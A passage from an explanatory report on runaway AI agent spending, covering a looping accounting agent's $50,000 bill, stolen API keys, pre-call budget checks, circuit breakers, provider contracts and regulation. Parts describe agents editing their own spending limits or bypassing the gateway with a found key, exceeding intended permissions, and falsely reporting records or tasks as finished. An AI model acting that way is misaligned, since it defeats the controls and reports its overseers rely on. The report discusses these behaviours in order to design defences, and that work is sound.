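For this to equal 36%, n times p must be about 0.45. If the typical company had run 10,000 sessions, about one in 22,000 would have run away with serious effects. If it had run a million, the rate would be about one in 2.2 million. The survey fits either rate because it doesn't include the number of sessions. By the same formula, ordinary overruns would be about eight times as common as serious ones. Real companies differ in how well they build and supervise agents, so these figures are only rough illustrations.

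Cognizant sells a product for controlling AI costs and presents its results as evidence that companies need such controls. It found that only 32% of organisations had software to stop an agent stuck repeating itself, but it doesn't report whether those organisations had fewer serious overruns, which would have been more informative than the headline figure.

Other surveys measure something broader. Lichtenberg cites one by the security company WitnessAI, in which 68% of American companies had at least some AI projects over budget in the past year. In Cognizant's survey the figure was 72%. Neither figure is a rate of runaway agents, because a project can also go over budget when staff like it and use it more than planned. Cross mentions an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance report in which most businesses running agents had an agent-related incident within a year. The report also found direct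 financial loss in more than a third of cases, but Cross's wording doesn't make clear whether that means businesses or incidents.

### Theft and deliberate waste

The largest and fastest bills tend to come from stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes several thefts of AI access that Mandiant handled in 2026. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. In one case, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours.

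The thieves resell the access through underground storefronts for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens. They don't pay for the tokens, so any sale is profitable, and the account owner's bill grows with the number of buyers.

Small customers can also lose large amounts this way. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in Claude charges in a single day. The agency had built a chatbot that used one of the cheaper Claude models, but the stolen keys gave access to all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Mystery company accidentally blew $500 million on Claude in a single month* reports that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget received an $18,000 bill in April after a security breach.

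An attacker can also waste money through somebody else's agent without stealing a key. Forcepoint has warned that attackers could exploit poorly controlled agents to run up their owners' costs, TechRadar reports. The DN42 case may be a real example. Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress traffic is data leaving AWS, which Amazon charges for). Another section describes attempts to trap the agent with "tarpits", which feed automated visitors endless useless material.

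It isn't clear how much these pranks added to the $6,531. The agent had chosen oversized servers and duplicated them by itself, so the case is still mainly an accident, but it is hard to classify as an incident with or without an attacker.

Some waste comes from employees. Amazon ranked staff by their use of AI on an internal leaderboard, and some gave agents needless tasks to raise their rank, according to Mint. Amazon later shut the leaderboard down. This use could look much like a runaway loop on a bill, although the agents were doing what people had asked.

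### How fast the money went

Dividing each amount by its duration makes the cases easier to compare. The first row of this table is the theft of model access described earlier. The OpenClaw row is a planned expense, included as a benchmark.

| Case | Type | Average spending per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of nearly $1 million in under eight hours | Theft | About $2,080 |
| Accounting agent | Accident | At least $833 |
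| Other thefts of over $100,000 in a day | Theft | At least $69 |
| OpenClaw's monthly bill | Planned use | $30 |
| Theft from the three-person agency | Theft | $10 |
| Amazon author matching | Accident | $8 |
| DN42 network scan | Mostly accident | $4.50 |
| GetOnStack, using its stated total | Accident | $3 |
| Maxio chief executive | Accident | 35 cents |

Tokita reports in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill* that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent project, incurred $1,305,088.81 in costs in one month, with 100 Codex agents running at once. The project used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests, an average of about 79,000 tokens and 17 cents per request.

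The accounting agent's calls were more unusual for their price than for their number. It made about 250 calls a minute for an hour, while OpenClaw's 100 agents together averaged about 176 requests a minute for a month. At 17 cents each, 15,000 calls would have cost only about $2,600. The accounting agent's calls cost nearly 20 times as much on average, which strengthens the suspicion that many of them were large database queries or that its prompts had grown far too large.

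An agent that averages $4.50 a minute over a day may have spent most of the money in a few hours, and the DN42 agent's costs probably rose as its servers multiplied. But uneven spending alone probably doesn't explain the hundredfold gap between the accounting agent and the next-fastest accident.

In the slower accidents, the size of the bill depended mainly on how long people took to notice. Amazon's author-matching job cost about $12,000 a day, so it would have taken around four days to reach $50,000. The DN42 agent would have taken more than a week at its average rate. Someone who checked costs every morning could have stopped either one well short of $50,000, even if the billing data lagged by a day.

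## Which limits would have stopped this agent?

A $500 budget, checked before every paid call, would have stopped the accounting agent after about 36 seconds at the incident's average call rate and price. Churchill recommends a total budget like this and a cap on the rate of calls for any agent that can spend money.

A budget might not have protected the company's ledger, because an agent with write access can damage many records for $500. The company needed separate controls to prevent the disrupted transactions, starting with limits on what the agent could change.

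### How a pre-call check works

The check runs in a program between the agent and the services it pays for, often a gateway. In outline, the program does this:

```
before each paid call:
    most = highest possible cost of this call
    in one indivisible step:
        allowed = (spent + reserved + most <= limit)
        if allowed:
            reserved = reserved + most
    if not allowed:
        refuse the call, halt the agent, notify a person
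    make the call
    in one indivisible step:
        reserved = reserved - most
        spent = spent + actual cost
```

Here "spent" is the cost of finished calls, and "reserved" is money held for calls still running. If no call costs more than its reservation, total spending can't pass the limit.

The program can work out the highest cost of a model call because it can measure the length of the prompt and limit the length of the answer. Suppose an agent sends GPT-6.2 Astra 100,000 tokens and allows up to 10,000 tokens of output. OpenAI charges up to $10 per million tokens for the input (the rate for storing it for reuse) and $40 per million for the output, so the program reserves $1.40. If OpenAI then reads 95,000 of those input tokens from its cache and the answer is only 500 tokens long, the call costs about 11 cents, and the program returns the other $1.29 to the budget.

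Database queries are harder to price in advance, because the cost may depend on how much data each one reads. Some data warehouses let customers limit how much data each query can read, and the program can reserve the price of that maximum.

Cautious reservations can stop an agent too early. If the accounting agent's calls averaged $3.33 but could have cost up to $10, about 42 calls in progress would have reserved about $420 of a $500 budget. The program would have refused the next call when the agent had spent only about $80. To avoid this, the program can make a call wait while others finish and release their unused money, and halt the agent only if there still isn't enough.

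The reservation matters because calls overlap. Without it, roughly 42 calls would still be running when finished calls reached the $500 limit, and they would add about $140. With 1,000 calls running, the overshoot would be about $3,330, more than six times the limit.

Checking and reserving have to be one indivisible step for the same reason. If $4 is left and two workers read the budget at the same moment, each will approve a $3.33 call, and together they will spend $6.66. A database can prevent this by making the second worker wait until the first has updated the total. Turgeman's *Don't Get Hacked* similarly advises developers whose web services call a paid model to "consume quota before the paid call". Its example is a short script that sends 2,000 requests, 50 at a time.

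A crash can leave a reservation in place after its call has ended. It is safer to treat the reserved money as spent until the provider's usage record shows otherwise, though this leaves a little less for useful work. Releasing it automatically after a minute or so is riskier because the provider may still charge for the call.

The budget also has to include everything the agent can buy. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security points out in a ReversingLabs article that one request to an agent can use tokens, trigger outside services, run code and start new cloud workloads. A budget for model calls alone would have missed the accounting agent's spending if most of it went on database queries. Rented servers need a different kind of reservation, because they cost money for as long as they run. The program could reserve one hour's rent at a time and shut the server down when the budget can't cover another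 hour.

### Keeping the agent away from its own budget

An agent trying hard to finish a task may treat a refused call as an error to fix. If it can edit the file that contains its limit, it may raise the limit. It might also find the model provider's key in a settings file and call the provider directly instead of through the gateway.

The company can prevent both by keeping the provider's key in the gateway and giving the agent a key that works only there. The agent can read how much money is left, but only a person with a separate login can add more. Attackers also target limits. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* cites an incident at the software company Sourcegraph that involved manipulation of API limits.

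Cloud accounts allow a similar separation. InfoQ recommends running each agent in its own AWS account, with a policy that blocks expensive types of server and any AI models the agent doesn't need. The policy is set from outside the account, so an agent can't remove it even with full control of the account. This policy would have blocked the DN42 agent's five large servers when the agent first requested them. But the agent could still have started any number of small servers, so the account would also need a limit on how many servers it can run.

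According to TechRadar, Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for API keys, users and teams. A budget per key works well if every agent has its own key. If the accounting agent shared a key with other programs, its loop could have used up the budget for all of them, and the charges would not have shown which program caused them.

The $500 limit should apply to the whole reconciliation job for the day, so that restarted runs and sub-agents don't each get a fresh $500. The gateway should also mark its refusal as final so that retry code doesn't resend the call.

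The budget program can itself break down. If the gateway can't read the current total, it can either let calls through unchecked or refuse them all. If it refuses them all, known as failing closed, every agent behind it stops working, which is tolerable for bookkeeping but much less so for a system that answers customers.

### The limits applied to the incident

The table applies several limits to the reported figures. It assumes that the agent made 15,000 calls, spread evenly over an hour, at $3.33 each, and that each limit covered every call and worked as designed. The row for three failures also assumes that one worker handled the record and made one ten-second call per attempt.

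| Control | When the agent stops | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after three failures on one record | 30 seconds | $10 |
| Halt after 50 paid calls without finishing a record | 12 seconds | $167 |
| $500 budget with reservations | Call 150, after 36 seconds | $500 |
| $500 budget without reservations | 36 seconds, plus calls in progress | $640 |
| Halt after 200 calls | 48 seconds | $667 |
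| Monitor that halts the agent after five minutes | 5 minutes | $4,200 |
| Engineer who stops the agent after half an hour | 30 minutes | $25,000 |
| Cap of 60 calls a minute, with no halt | It doesn't stop | $12,000 an hour |

The 200-call limit comes from Churchill, who imagines the agent stopping when it reaches its rate cap. Many rate caps only slow a program down, but a slower program loses less money before another control stops it. With a cap of 60 calls a minute, the five-minute monitor would have limited the loss to about $1,000 instead of $4,200.

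These results assume that the agent spent at an even pace, which matters more for some controls than for others. If the agent made all its calls in the first ten minutes, it spent $5,000 a minute. The five-minute monitor would then have let it spend $25,000, while the $500 budget would have stopped it after six seconds.

Limits on the number of calls have a similar weakness when prices vary. Two hundred calls cost $20 at ten cents each and $9,800 at $49 each, and both prices are possible if the $3.33 average includes a few very expensive calls. Of the limits in the table, only the budget with reservations caps the loss at a fixed amount whatever the speed and price of the calls, provided the program doesn't underestimate the cost of a call.

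The $10 figure is the least reliable. The total would be $420 if 42 workers each failed three times on a different record, or if one worker made three attempts that each set off 42 paid calls. If the formatting tool was broken for every record, the job could spend $10,000 on a ledger with 1,000 unfinished records without failing more than three times on any of them. A second limit on failures across the whole job would catch that case.

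The right budget depends on what the job normally costs and how much that varies. If a normal reconciliation run cost $15, a $500 budget would leave room even for the thirtyfold extremes that Bai and colleagues saw in programming tasks, while a $30 budget might stop quite a few useful runs.

A $500 budget would have saved the company $49,500. If a bookkeeper can finish an interrupted record for $10, the budget could stop the agent unnecessarily 4,950 times before those stops cost as much as it saved.

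### Detecting a loop by its lack of progress

An agent stuck in a loop can still waste its whole budget, so it helps to detect the loop earlier. Counting repeated steps is an unreliable way to do this, because a stuck agent can vary its attempts and successful runs often repeat steps too.

A better test is whether the work is moving forward. In reconciliation, a program outside the agent can count the records that have passed an independent check, such as whether the ledger entry matches the bank statement. If the agent makes 50 paid calls without adding to that count, the program halts it. At its average rate, the accounting agent would have made those 50 calls in 12 seconds.

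The check has to be independent because an agent can mark a record as finished when it isn't. A difficult record may need more than 50 calls, in which case a strict progress test would stop the agent before it found the answer. Measuring progress is harder for open-ended work such as research, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the answer requires.

A company could instead have a second AI model read the agent's history and judge whether it is stuck. This should catch loops in which every attempt is worded differently, but it adds to the bill. If the second model read every prompt in full at the same price, it would double the input cost. If it read only a short extract after every 20 calls, it would be far cheaper but would find the loop a little later.

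Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if loops are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 gets stuck, and a detector catches 95% of stuck runs but stops 2% of healthy ones. In 10,000 runs, it would stop nine or ten stuck runs and about 200 healthy ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. These rates are invented, but medical screening for rare diseases has the same problem.

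The company can reduce the harm from false alarms by making the first response mild. When the detector flags a possible loop, the program could set that record aside and let the agent continue with the next one, so a false alarm would delay one record instead of stopping a night's work. The program would halt the whole job only if the detector flagged several records in a row.

### What should trip a circuit breaker?

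Programmers borrowed the circuit breaker from electrical wiring. In the usual software version, requests pass through while the breaker is closed. If too many fail, the breaker opens and blocks further requests. After a waiting period it lets one test request through, and it closes again if that request succeeds.

This design works better for a service that is temporarily down than for a bad record, which will be just as bad after the wait. If the breaker let through one $3.33 test call a minute, a stuck agent would spend $2,400 in twelve hours. An agent's breaker should therefore stay open until a person has dealt with the cause.

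The signal a breaker monitors matters as much as its reset rule. A breaker that monitored only the model provider's error rate would probably have stayed closed for the whole hour, since the failure in Churchill's account was in the formatting tool. To stop the agent, it would have had to monitor tool errors, the rate of spending, or both. A breaker set to trip at $100 in any minute would have opened after about seven seconds.

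But a threshold based on speed can trip during legitimate bursts of work. When staff close the books at the end of the month, the busiest time for an accounts department, a reconciliation agent may have several times its usual number of records. A threshold based on an ordinary day could halt the agent when the company most needs it. The company could raise the threshold on known busy days, or have the breaker trip only when spending is high and the agent is finishing few records.

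Google Cloud describes a breaker between the model and its tools that forces the agent back to a safe state when it attempts something dangerous. The breaker limits the damage from a bad action but doesn't make one less likely. Google Cloud also argues that an agent should recognise when input is missing. Its example is a sensor that stops sending data, and the accounting agent's null value was a similar gap.

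Stopping an agent safely takes some planning if it edits a ledger, because a breaker that cuts it off between two related changes can leave money deducted from one account but not yet added to another. OWASP recommends that systems degrade gracefully under heavy load instead of failing completely, and the same idea can apply to stopping an agent. The program could finish or undo the current change, save a list of completed records, then stop.

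Ordinary code should handle that shutdown, because an agent stuck in a loop may never get to it. If the company warned the agent at $450 and left it the last $50 for cleanup, that $50 would last 3.6 seconds at the accounting agent's rate of spending.

### Passing the record to a person

An agent that can't process a record should put it in a queue for a bookkeeper and go on to the next. This handles most bad records without waking anyone. The queue entry should include the original record, the error, the corrections the agent tried and any changes it made, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to start from the beginning.

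A halted job is more urgent, especially if live transactions have stopped. The program can then page an engineer, but it should halt the agent first, because every minute the agent runs while waiting for an answer costs $833. With the agent halted, the company loses a night's bookkeeping if nobody reads the page until morning.

People often respond slowly. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) reports a survey in which 58% of organisations said they took five hours or longer to detect and respond to incidents with AI agents. At the accounting agent's pace, five hours would cost $250,000. Even a cap of 60 calls a minute would allow $60,000 of spending in that time.

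The survey covered security incidents, which may take longer to recognise than a stalled accounting job, but it is still a good reason not to rely only on a person to stop an agent. Unclear ownership adds to the delay. The Cloud Security Alliance found that organisations often can't say with confidence who is responsible for an agent, so an alert may not reach anyone responsible for acting on it.

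An engineer who gets ten false alarms a night will soon ignore them or raise the alert threshold. Google Cloud's *10 tips for governing AI agents* suggests limits on how often an agent acts, with alerts that require human authorisation. Requests for approval can fail in the same way as false alarms, because a reviewer who has approved the last 200 without finding a problem probably won't pay much attention to the next one. Asking rarely helps, as does showing the reviewer what the agent has already spent and achieved.

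### Protecting the ledger

In the collection by Halamish and Tokarev, damage to data is far more common than financial harm. A spending limit can't prevent most of this damage, because deleting a table may cost almost nothing.

We don't know how the accounting agent disrupted transactions, and each possible cause calls for a different control. Another possibility, listed in the fifth row of this table, is that the agent got stuck halfway through changing records. Databases often lock records while a program changes them, so this could have kept other programs waiting.

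| Possible cause of the disruption | Control that addresses it | Effect of a $500 budget |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote bad entries | Read-only access, with proposed changes | Fewer bad entries |
| Its queries slowed the database | A separate copy for the agent to read | A much shorter slowdown |
| It used up a quota shared with other systems | A quota of its own | Probably prevents it |
| Staff revoked credentials that other programs used | Credentials of its own | Less need for an emergency shutdown |
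| It locked records and didn't release them | A time limit on each change | Little, unless the halt releases the locks |

Least privilege covers several of these rows. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks whether an agent has its own identity, with credentials that reach only the data and tools it needs. If it does, staff can shut off a runaway agent without shutting off anything else. The agent can also read from a copy of the ledger that is a few minutes old, so even 15,000 queries wouldn't reach the live database.

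Agents with more access than they need sometimes use the extra access. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, while 53% said theirs did so occasionally or sometimes. It gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers but instead emails one to request a quote. Without access to email, the agent could not have sent that message, however it interpreted its instructions.

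Churchill recommends letting an accounting agent propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. The agent could write each proposal to a separate table, with the record's number, its current value, the suggested value and a reason. A program with write access could then check that debits still equal credits, that the amount is below a set threshold, and that nobody has changed the record since the agent read it. The program could enter proposals that pass into the ledger and send the rest to a bookkeeper.

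The second check shouldn't be another copy of the same agent with the same instructions, because it might make the same mistake. Simple rules are better at catching impossible entries, though they will miss a plausible correction to the wrong account. A bookkeeper is more likely to catch that, but reviewing all 100 proposals a day at three minutes each would take five hours.

A runaway agent could also flood the bookkeeper reviewing its work with thousands of proposals about one record. Allowing only one open proposal per record prevents this. The agent can replace its earlier proposal, and the bookkeeper sees only one line for that record.

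Google has added similar human checks to CodeMender, its AI tool for finding and fixing software security flaws. The checks cover writing local files and running commands, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*. Each check delays the work, so checks make more sense for actions that could break a live system than for those that only read data.

Some agents will still need to write directly, and their changes should be easy to undo. Bookkeepers cancel a mistaken $1,200 payment by adding an opposite entry rather than erasing the original, so an auditor can see both. An agent's program can do the same and label every entry with the run that produced it. Staff could then find and reverse everything from a bad run in one operation, provided no other work depends on those entries yet.

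Two standard database techniques also limit the damage from a sudden stop. A transaction groups related changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. A unique number for each intended change lets the database recognise and ignore retries, which prevents an agent from posting the same correction fifty times. The transaction should be short and have a time limit, because a stuck agent could otherwise hold locks that block other work.

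None of this can undo a payment that has already gone to another bank or an email that a customer has read. Actions like these must be approved before the agent takes them.

### What the published guidance recommends

Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's September report includes advice to decide which systems AI may access and which risks are acceptable. Security teams can save money by using small models for routine work and more powerful ones for difficult investigations. A cheaper model would have reduced the accounting agent's bill if most of the charges were for tokens, but would not have ended the loop, and a weaker model might have been more likely to get stuck.

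In its March edition, Mandiant also advised monitoring the order in which agents use their tools, to spot illogical chains, such as an agent reading a database and immediately calling an outside service, which could be a sign of theft. The accounting agent's steps may each have looked logical, so a monitor would have needed to track how often they occurred.

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends limits on requests, timeouts for demanding operations, and a cap on both queued and total actions. The cap on total actions fits the accounting case best, since it would have ended the loop no matter how fast the agent worked. The entry also recommends automatic scaling to handle changing demand, but scaling without a cost limit can make a loop more expensive, because the system rents extra capacity to serve it.

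All six example scenarios in the OWASP entry involve an attacker, and many of its measures, such as watermarking a model's output, don't apply to an agent stuck on a bad record. Its advice on least privilege covers access to stored models and training systems, not to a ledger. A company that followed the entry exactly might therefore have limited the accounting agent's requests but still let it write to the billing databases.

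More recent guidance deals with loops directly. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the security testing firm Citadelo, recommends hard spending caps and circuit breakers that limit loops, recursion depth and fan-out (the number of parallel tasks one step can start). Pillar Security's *Runaway Agent / Reasoning Loop DoS* recommends limits on tool calls, tokens and layers of sub-agents, with loop detection and separate rate limits for each agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* adds manual approval for high-cost actions. In the accounting case, a rule requiring approval for each call over, say, $100 might never have applied, because the agent's calls averaged only $3.33. Approval would have had to depend on the running total.

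These recommendations mostly agree, but that is weak evidence that they work. Several come from companies that sell security services, and they may be repeating one another. OWASP reports no test of its limits on requests or actions. Churchill says his company gives every task a budget, but he doesn't report how often a budget has stopped an agent or how many useful tasks it has interrupted. InfoQ concludes that existing AWS controls would have blocked the calls in both incidents it describes. That is a reasonable inference from how the controls work, but nobody replayed the incidents to check.

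### Measuring the money saved and the tasks lost

A hard limit stopped a program in Forcepoint's simulation, but it doesn't take an elaborate experiment to show that a limit can do this. A test is more useful for measuring how many worthwhile tasks a limit would cut short.

A company can estimate this from its own records. If run i cost cᵢ dollars, a limit of L dollars would have saved

money saved = the sum of (cᵢ − L) over all runs that cost more than L

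and the tasks lost are the successful runs among them. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 runs. Of these, 980 cost less than $20, 19 cost about $50 each, and one looped until it had cost $50,000. Fifteen of the $50 runs succeeded. A $500 limit would have saved $49,500 without losing any of them. A $20 limit would have saved another $1,050, but it would have cut short all fifteen.

The $20 limit is better than the $500 limit only if a person can finish each interrupted task for less than about $70. In this example, nearly all of the saving comes from having either limit.

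Bai and colleagues found that extra spending did little for accuracy, which suggests that moderate limits might not cause many tasks to fail. But they compared runs that ended on their own. A run that a limit stops at the same cost may be close to an answer without having produced one, so their results don't show how many tasks would fail under a limit.

Past runs also can't show how an agent would behave if it knew its budget. A budget-aware agent's prompt includes a running total of what it has spent or has left. The agent might choose cheaper steps or hand over a difficult record sooner, but it might also rush, skip checks, or falsely report success before the money runs out. An agent's own cost forecast is a bad basis for the limit because agents tend to guess too low.

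To measure budget awareness properly, researchers would give the same agent the same tasks with no limit, with a hidden limit, and with a limit the agent can see. Some of the tasks should be impossible, as handling the accounting agent's record may have been. They would then compare total cost, correct results, false reports of success and requests for help. They should test a loop detector the same way, and include long runs that are making progress to count how often it stops one by mistake.

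The company could try a smaller version on its own agent before giving it access to anything live. Engineers would put a null value in a copy of the ledger, make the formatting tool fail, and set the budget to $5. They would check that the agent stops, that no change is left half-finished, and that the message reaches someone who knows how to respond. Repeating the test with 42 workers at once would show whether the reservation works. Together, the workers should still spend no more than $5.

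## Who pays when an agent overspends?

Under the standard terms of AWS, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, customers are responsible for what happens under their accounts. Under those terms, the financial company would have owed the $50,000 unless its provider agreed to reduce the bill. But large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so the company's terms may have been different.

### What the contracts say

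AWS's customer agreement (2026) makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for the fees those accounts incur. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has a similar rule, and OpenAI charges customers based on its own calculation of their usage. ConductAtlas quotes an equivalent clause from Google Cloud's terms. Google's 2019 terms already made customers responsible for "any use" of their accounts.

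Some newer terms mention agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users of its agentic features responsible for the actions those features take and for setting "appropriate limits". Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* makes customers responsible for what AI features and outside tools do on their behalf. A company would therefore gain little by arguing that the model, not an employee, made the calls.

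Vercel's terms also let it charge early when usage is unusually high or suspicious, and AWS's terms let it do so when it suspects fraud or thinks a customer might not pay. An early charge could alert the customer sooner, but neither clause requires the provider to stop the spending.

Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives customers 30 days from the invoice date to dispute a bill and expects them to pay any undisputed part in the meantime. AWS doesn't let customers deduct their own claims from what they owe, and it can charge 1.5% a month on late payments, which is $750 a month on a $50,000 bill. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal negotiation before either side can go to arbitration.

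Providers often answer complaints about unexpected charges by citing "shared responsibility", the principle that the provider secures its platform and the customer secures what it controls, such as its passwords, keys and settings. Because the principle is about security, it fits a stolen key better than a loop in which nobody broke in. But a company that builds its own agent also controls the agent's tools, database access and spending limits, so the same reasoning would make the customer responsible for the accounting agent's failure.

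### The $82,000 Gemini bill

A theft in February 2026 tested how firmly a provider would apply this principle. Three developers in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, or about $12 every two days. Over 48 hours between 11 and 12 February, someone used their stolen key to run up $82,314.44 in charges, mostly for Gemini 3 Pro's image and text models.

The developers deleted the stolen key, switched off the Gemini API, changed their other credentials and asked Google for help. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a Google representative cited shared responsibility and indicated that the charges would probably stand. One of the developers also filed a report with the FBI. According to Xakep's *Из-за украденного хакерами API-ключа разработчик потратил на Gemini 82 000 долларов* (2026), the developer said that paying even a third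 of the bill would bankrupt the company. Google had not offered a reduction when Maruccia covered the dispute in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, and none of these reports gives a final outcome.

Research that Xakep also describes makes Google's position look weaker. The security company Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found 2,863 working Google keys that gave access to Gemini. Developers had created these keys for services such as Google Maps, and Google had told them that such keys weren't secret and could go into a web page's code. If someone later enabled Gemini in the same project, anyone could use the old public key to run up Gemini charges.

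Google first rejected Truffle's report in November 2025, saying the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the problem as a bug after the researchers found examples in Google's own systems. A provider can reasonably expect customers to protect a key they know is secret, but not to hide one it told them to publish. Some Reddit users suspected that the Mexican developers' key was exposed this way, but nobody has confirmed this.

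The developers also complained that Google had no basic safeguard against such a jump in spending. Google introduced project spend caps for the Gemini API on 16 March, about a month after the theft, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). The caps may weaken later refund requests, because customers can no longer say that Google offered no cap, and Google can ask why they didn't set one.

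### How often do providers reduce the bill?

Three other customers described their disputes on Google's developer forum, in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours* and *Following up on closed billing bug thread*. The table compares their accounts with the Mexican case and the DN42 bill.

| Customer | Disputed charges | Cause, according to the customer | Latest reported outcome |
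|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in Mexico | $82,314 | Stolen key | No reduction offered |
| South Korean startup | About $67,000 | Old key from 2016 | First request denied, appeal under way |
| Owner of an old Maps key | $19,522 | Attackers using a key from 2018 | Full reduction approved after almost three months, not yet processed |
| Independent developer | $8,367 | Fault in Google's platform | 90% reduction |
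| DN42 operator | $6,531 | Agent's oversized and duplicated servers | Reduced to $1,894 |

These cases show that a first refusal may not be final and that getting a refund can take months. They also suggest that customers who did nothing wrong may not get a full refund. The independent developer blamed a fault in Google's platform but still had to pay about $837. The cases can't show how often providers agree to refunds, because customers who get one quickly have little reason to post on a forum.

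The delay can do harm even if the refund eventually comes. The owner of the old Maps key bought Google's services through a reseller, which could no longer postpone the invoice because Google had already taken the money from the reseller's credit. A global financial company could easily wait three months for a disputed $50,000, but a small business may run out of cash in that time.

The DN42 bill is the closest comparison to the accounting agent's bill, since an agent caused most of it by accident. The DN42 operator's bill fell by 71%, and the same reduction would have cut $50,000 to about $14,500. A provider may be more generous to a hobbyist than to a financial company, which has specialist staff and can afford to pay. But it might also forgive a large customer's charges to keep its future business, which is worth far more than one bill.

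### Could a supplier be liable?

The company could try to recover the money from whoever supplied the model or the cloud service, but it would have to show that the supplier broke a promise. AWS and Anthropic offer their services "as is". Anthropic also makes customers responsible for judging whether a model's output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Even if the model was wrong to keep requesting another correction, its supplier may not have breached that contract.

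OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives customers a slightly stronger basis for a claim, because it promises that the services will broadly match their documentation. If a company had turned on one of OpenAI's enforced spending limits and an agent still spent $50,000 beyond it, the company could point to the documentation, which allows only a small amount of extra usage. Its case would be much weaker if it had never turned the limit on.

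Anthropic's terms limit the damages from a successful claim to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that had paid $200,000 could in theory recover the whole $50,000, while one that had paid $180 a month could recover only $2,160. AWS has a similar limit, based on what the customer paid for the service that caused the loss. Both companies also exclude lost profits, which could be the larger loss if live transactions stopped. These limits don't reduce what a customer owes for its usage, as AWS states explicitly.

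If one of the financial company's clients sued AWS over a disrupted payment, AWS's customer agreement would generally also require the company to defend AWS and cover its losses.

If another firm built the agent, the company would have a separate contract with that firm and possibly a better claim. A builder that promised a working spending limit and forgot to include one has broken a specific promise, which is easier to prove than a general complaint about the model. The public accounts don't identify the builder, so the company may have built the agent itself and have nobody else to claim against.

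Product-liability law is unlikely to cover an agent's overspending in Europe. New EU rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate people for harm such as injury or damage to personal property, so a company can't use them to recover a cloud bill.

### Would insurance cover it?

Whether insurance pays depends on which events the policy lists. Some cyber policies pay for cloud charges when a criminal uses the customer's account without permission. The accounting agent had permission, so this cover probably wouldn't apply, although it could have helped the Mexican developers.

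Other policies include "system failure" cover, which can pay for income lost in an unplanned outage even without an attack. This might apply to the disrupted transactions, but cover usually starts only after a waiting period of several hours. The loop lasted less than an hour, so the company could claim only if the disruption continued well after the loop ended.

The $50,000 itself is harder to insure as an accident because the company received the computing services it paid for, even if they were useless, so an insurer could treat the charges as an ordinary business expense. If an outside firm built the agent, that firm's professional liability insurance might cover a claim against it for faulty work. A company that wants protection against its own agents' bills would do best to get a policy that explicitly covers accidental usage charges.

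### Who answers for it inside the company?

In TechRadar's report, Forcepoint pointed out a gap between security and finance teams. A company can close it by giving each agent one owner. The finance department is a natural choice for an accounting agent because it uses the agent's work and would notice the cost, though it would still need engineers to build the spending limits. If the bill went to a central technology budget instead, the department that wanted the agent would have less reason to ask for a low limit.

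Security chiefs often fear they will be blamed. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports on an October 2026 survey by the security company Trellix of 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The survey covered insider incidents, in which someone or something with legitimate access causes harm. Of the officers, 69% worried about their own liability, and 92% said their accountability for such incidents had grown over the year.

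These figures measure worry, not an individual's legal risk, and the survey had no question specifically about runaway bills. But the accounting case fits the survey's idea of an insider incident, because the agent caused the damage using access the company had given it. Respondents said detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours, so a security chief held responsible for such a bill would need the authority to set limits in advance.

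Finance chiefs have a part in this too. Experts interviewed in *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) advise companies to assess the risks and safeguards before giving agents access to critical systems. Alexis notes that the risk grows when an agent meets an obstacle and has no safe way to stop, which is close to what Churchill describes. Someone who approves an agent's budget could reasonably ask for evidence that the agent can stop.

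### What a financial regulator would ask

A financial regulator would probably care more about the disrupted transactions than about the cloud bill. One relevant law is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms since January 2025. Nobody has reported where the accounting agent's company operates, so DORA may not apply to it, though a global provider may well do business in the EU.

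DORA covers unplanned events that compromise a firm's systems and harm its data or services, even if no attacker is involved. A firm has to record these incidents, find their causes and report major ones to its regulator. An incident without a break-in generally counts as major if it affects critical services and passes at least two of several thresholds for matters such as the clients and transactions affected, the length of the disruption and the cost.

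The $50,000 bill alone would not have reached the €100,000 cost threshold, though repairing the ledger might have pushed the total higher. The incident could also have counted as major without passing that threshold if it stopped enough transactions for long enough. A much cheaper loop could therefore be reportable even if a $50,000 loop in a test system is not.

DORA makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the firm remains responsible when it buys technology from someone else. The board can't pass this duty to its security chief or a cloud provider. But 74% of security chiefs in Trellix's survey said their board didn't clearly understand insider risk.

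Firms must also restrict system access to what approved work requires. If Churchill is right that the accounting agent needed only to read the billing databases, its permission to change them could be harder to justify to a regulator than the $50,000 bill.
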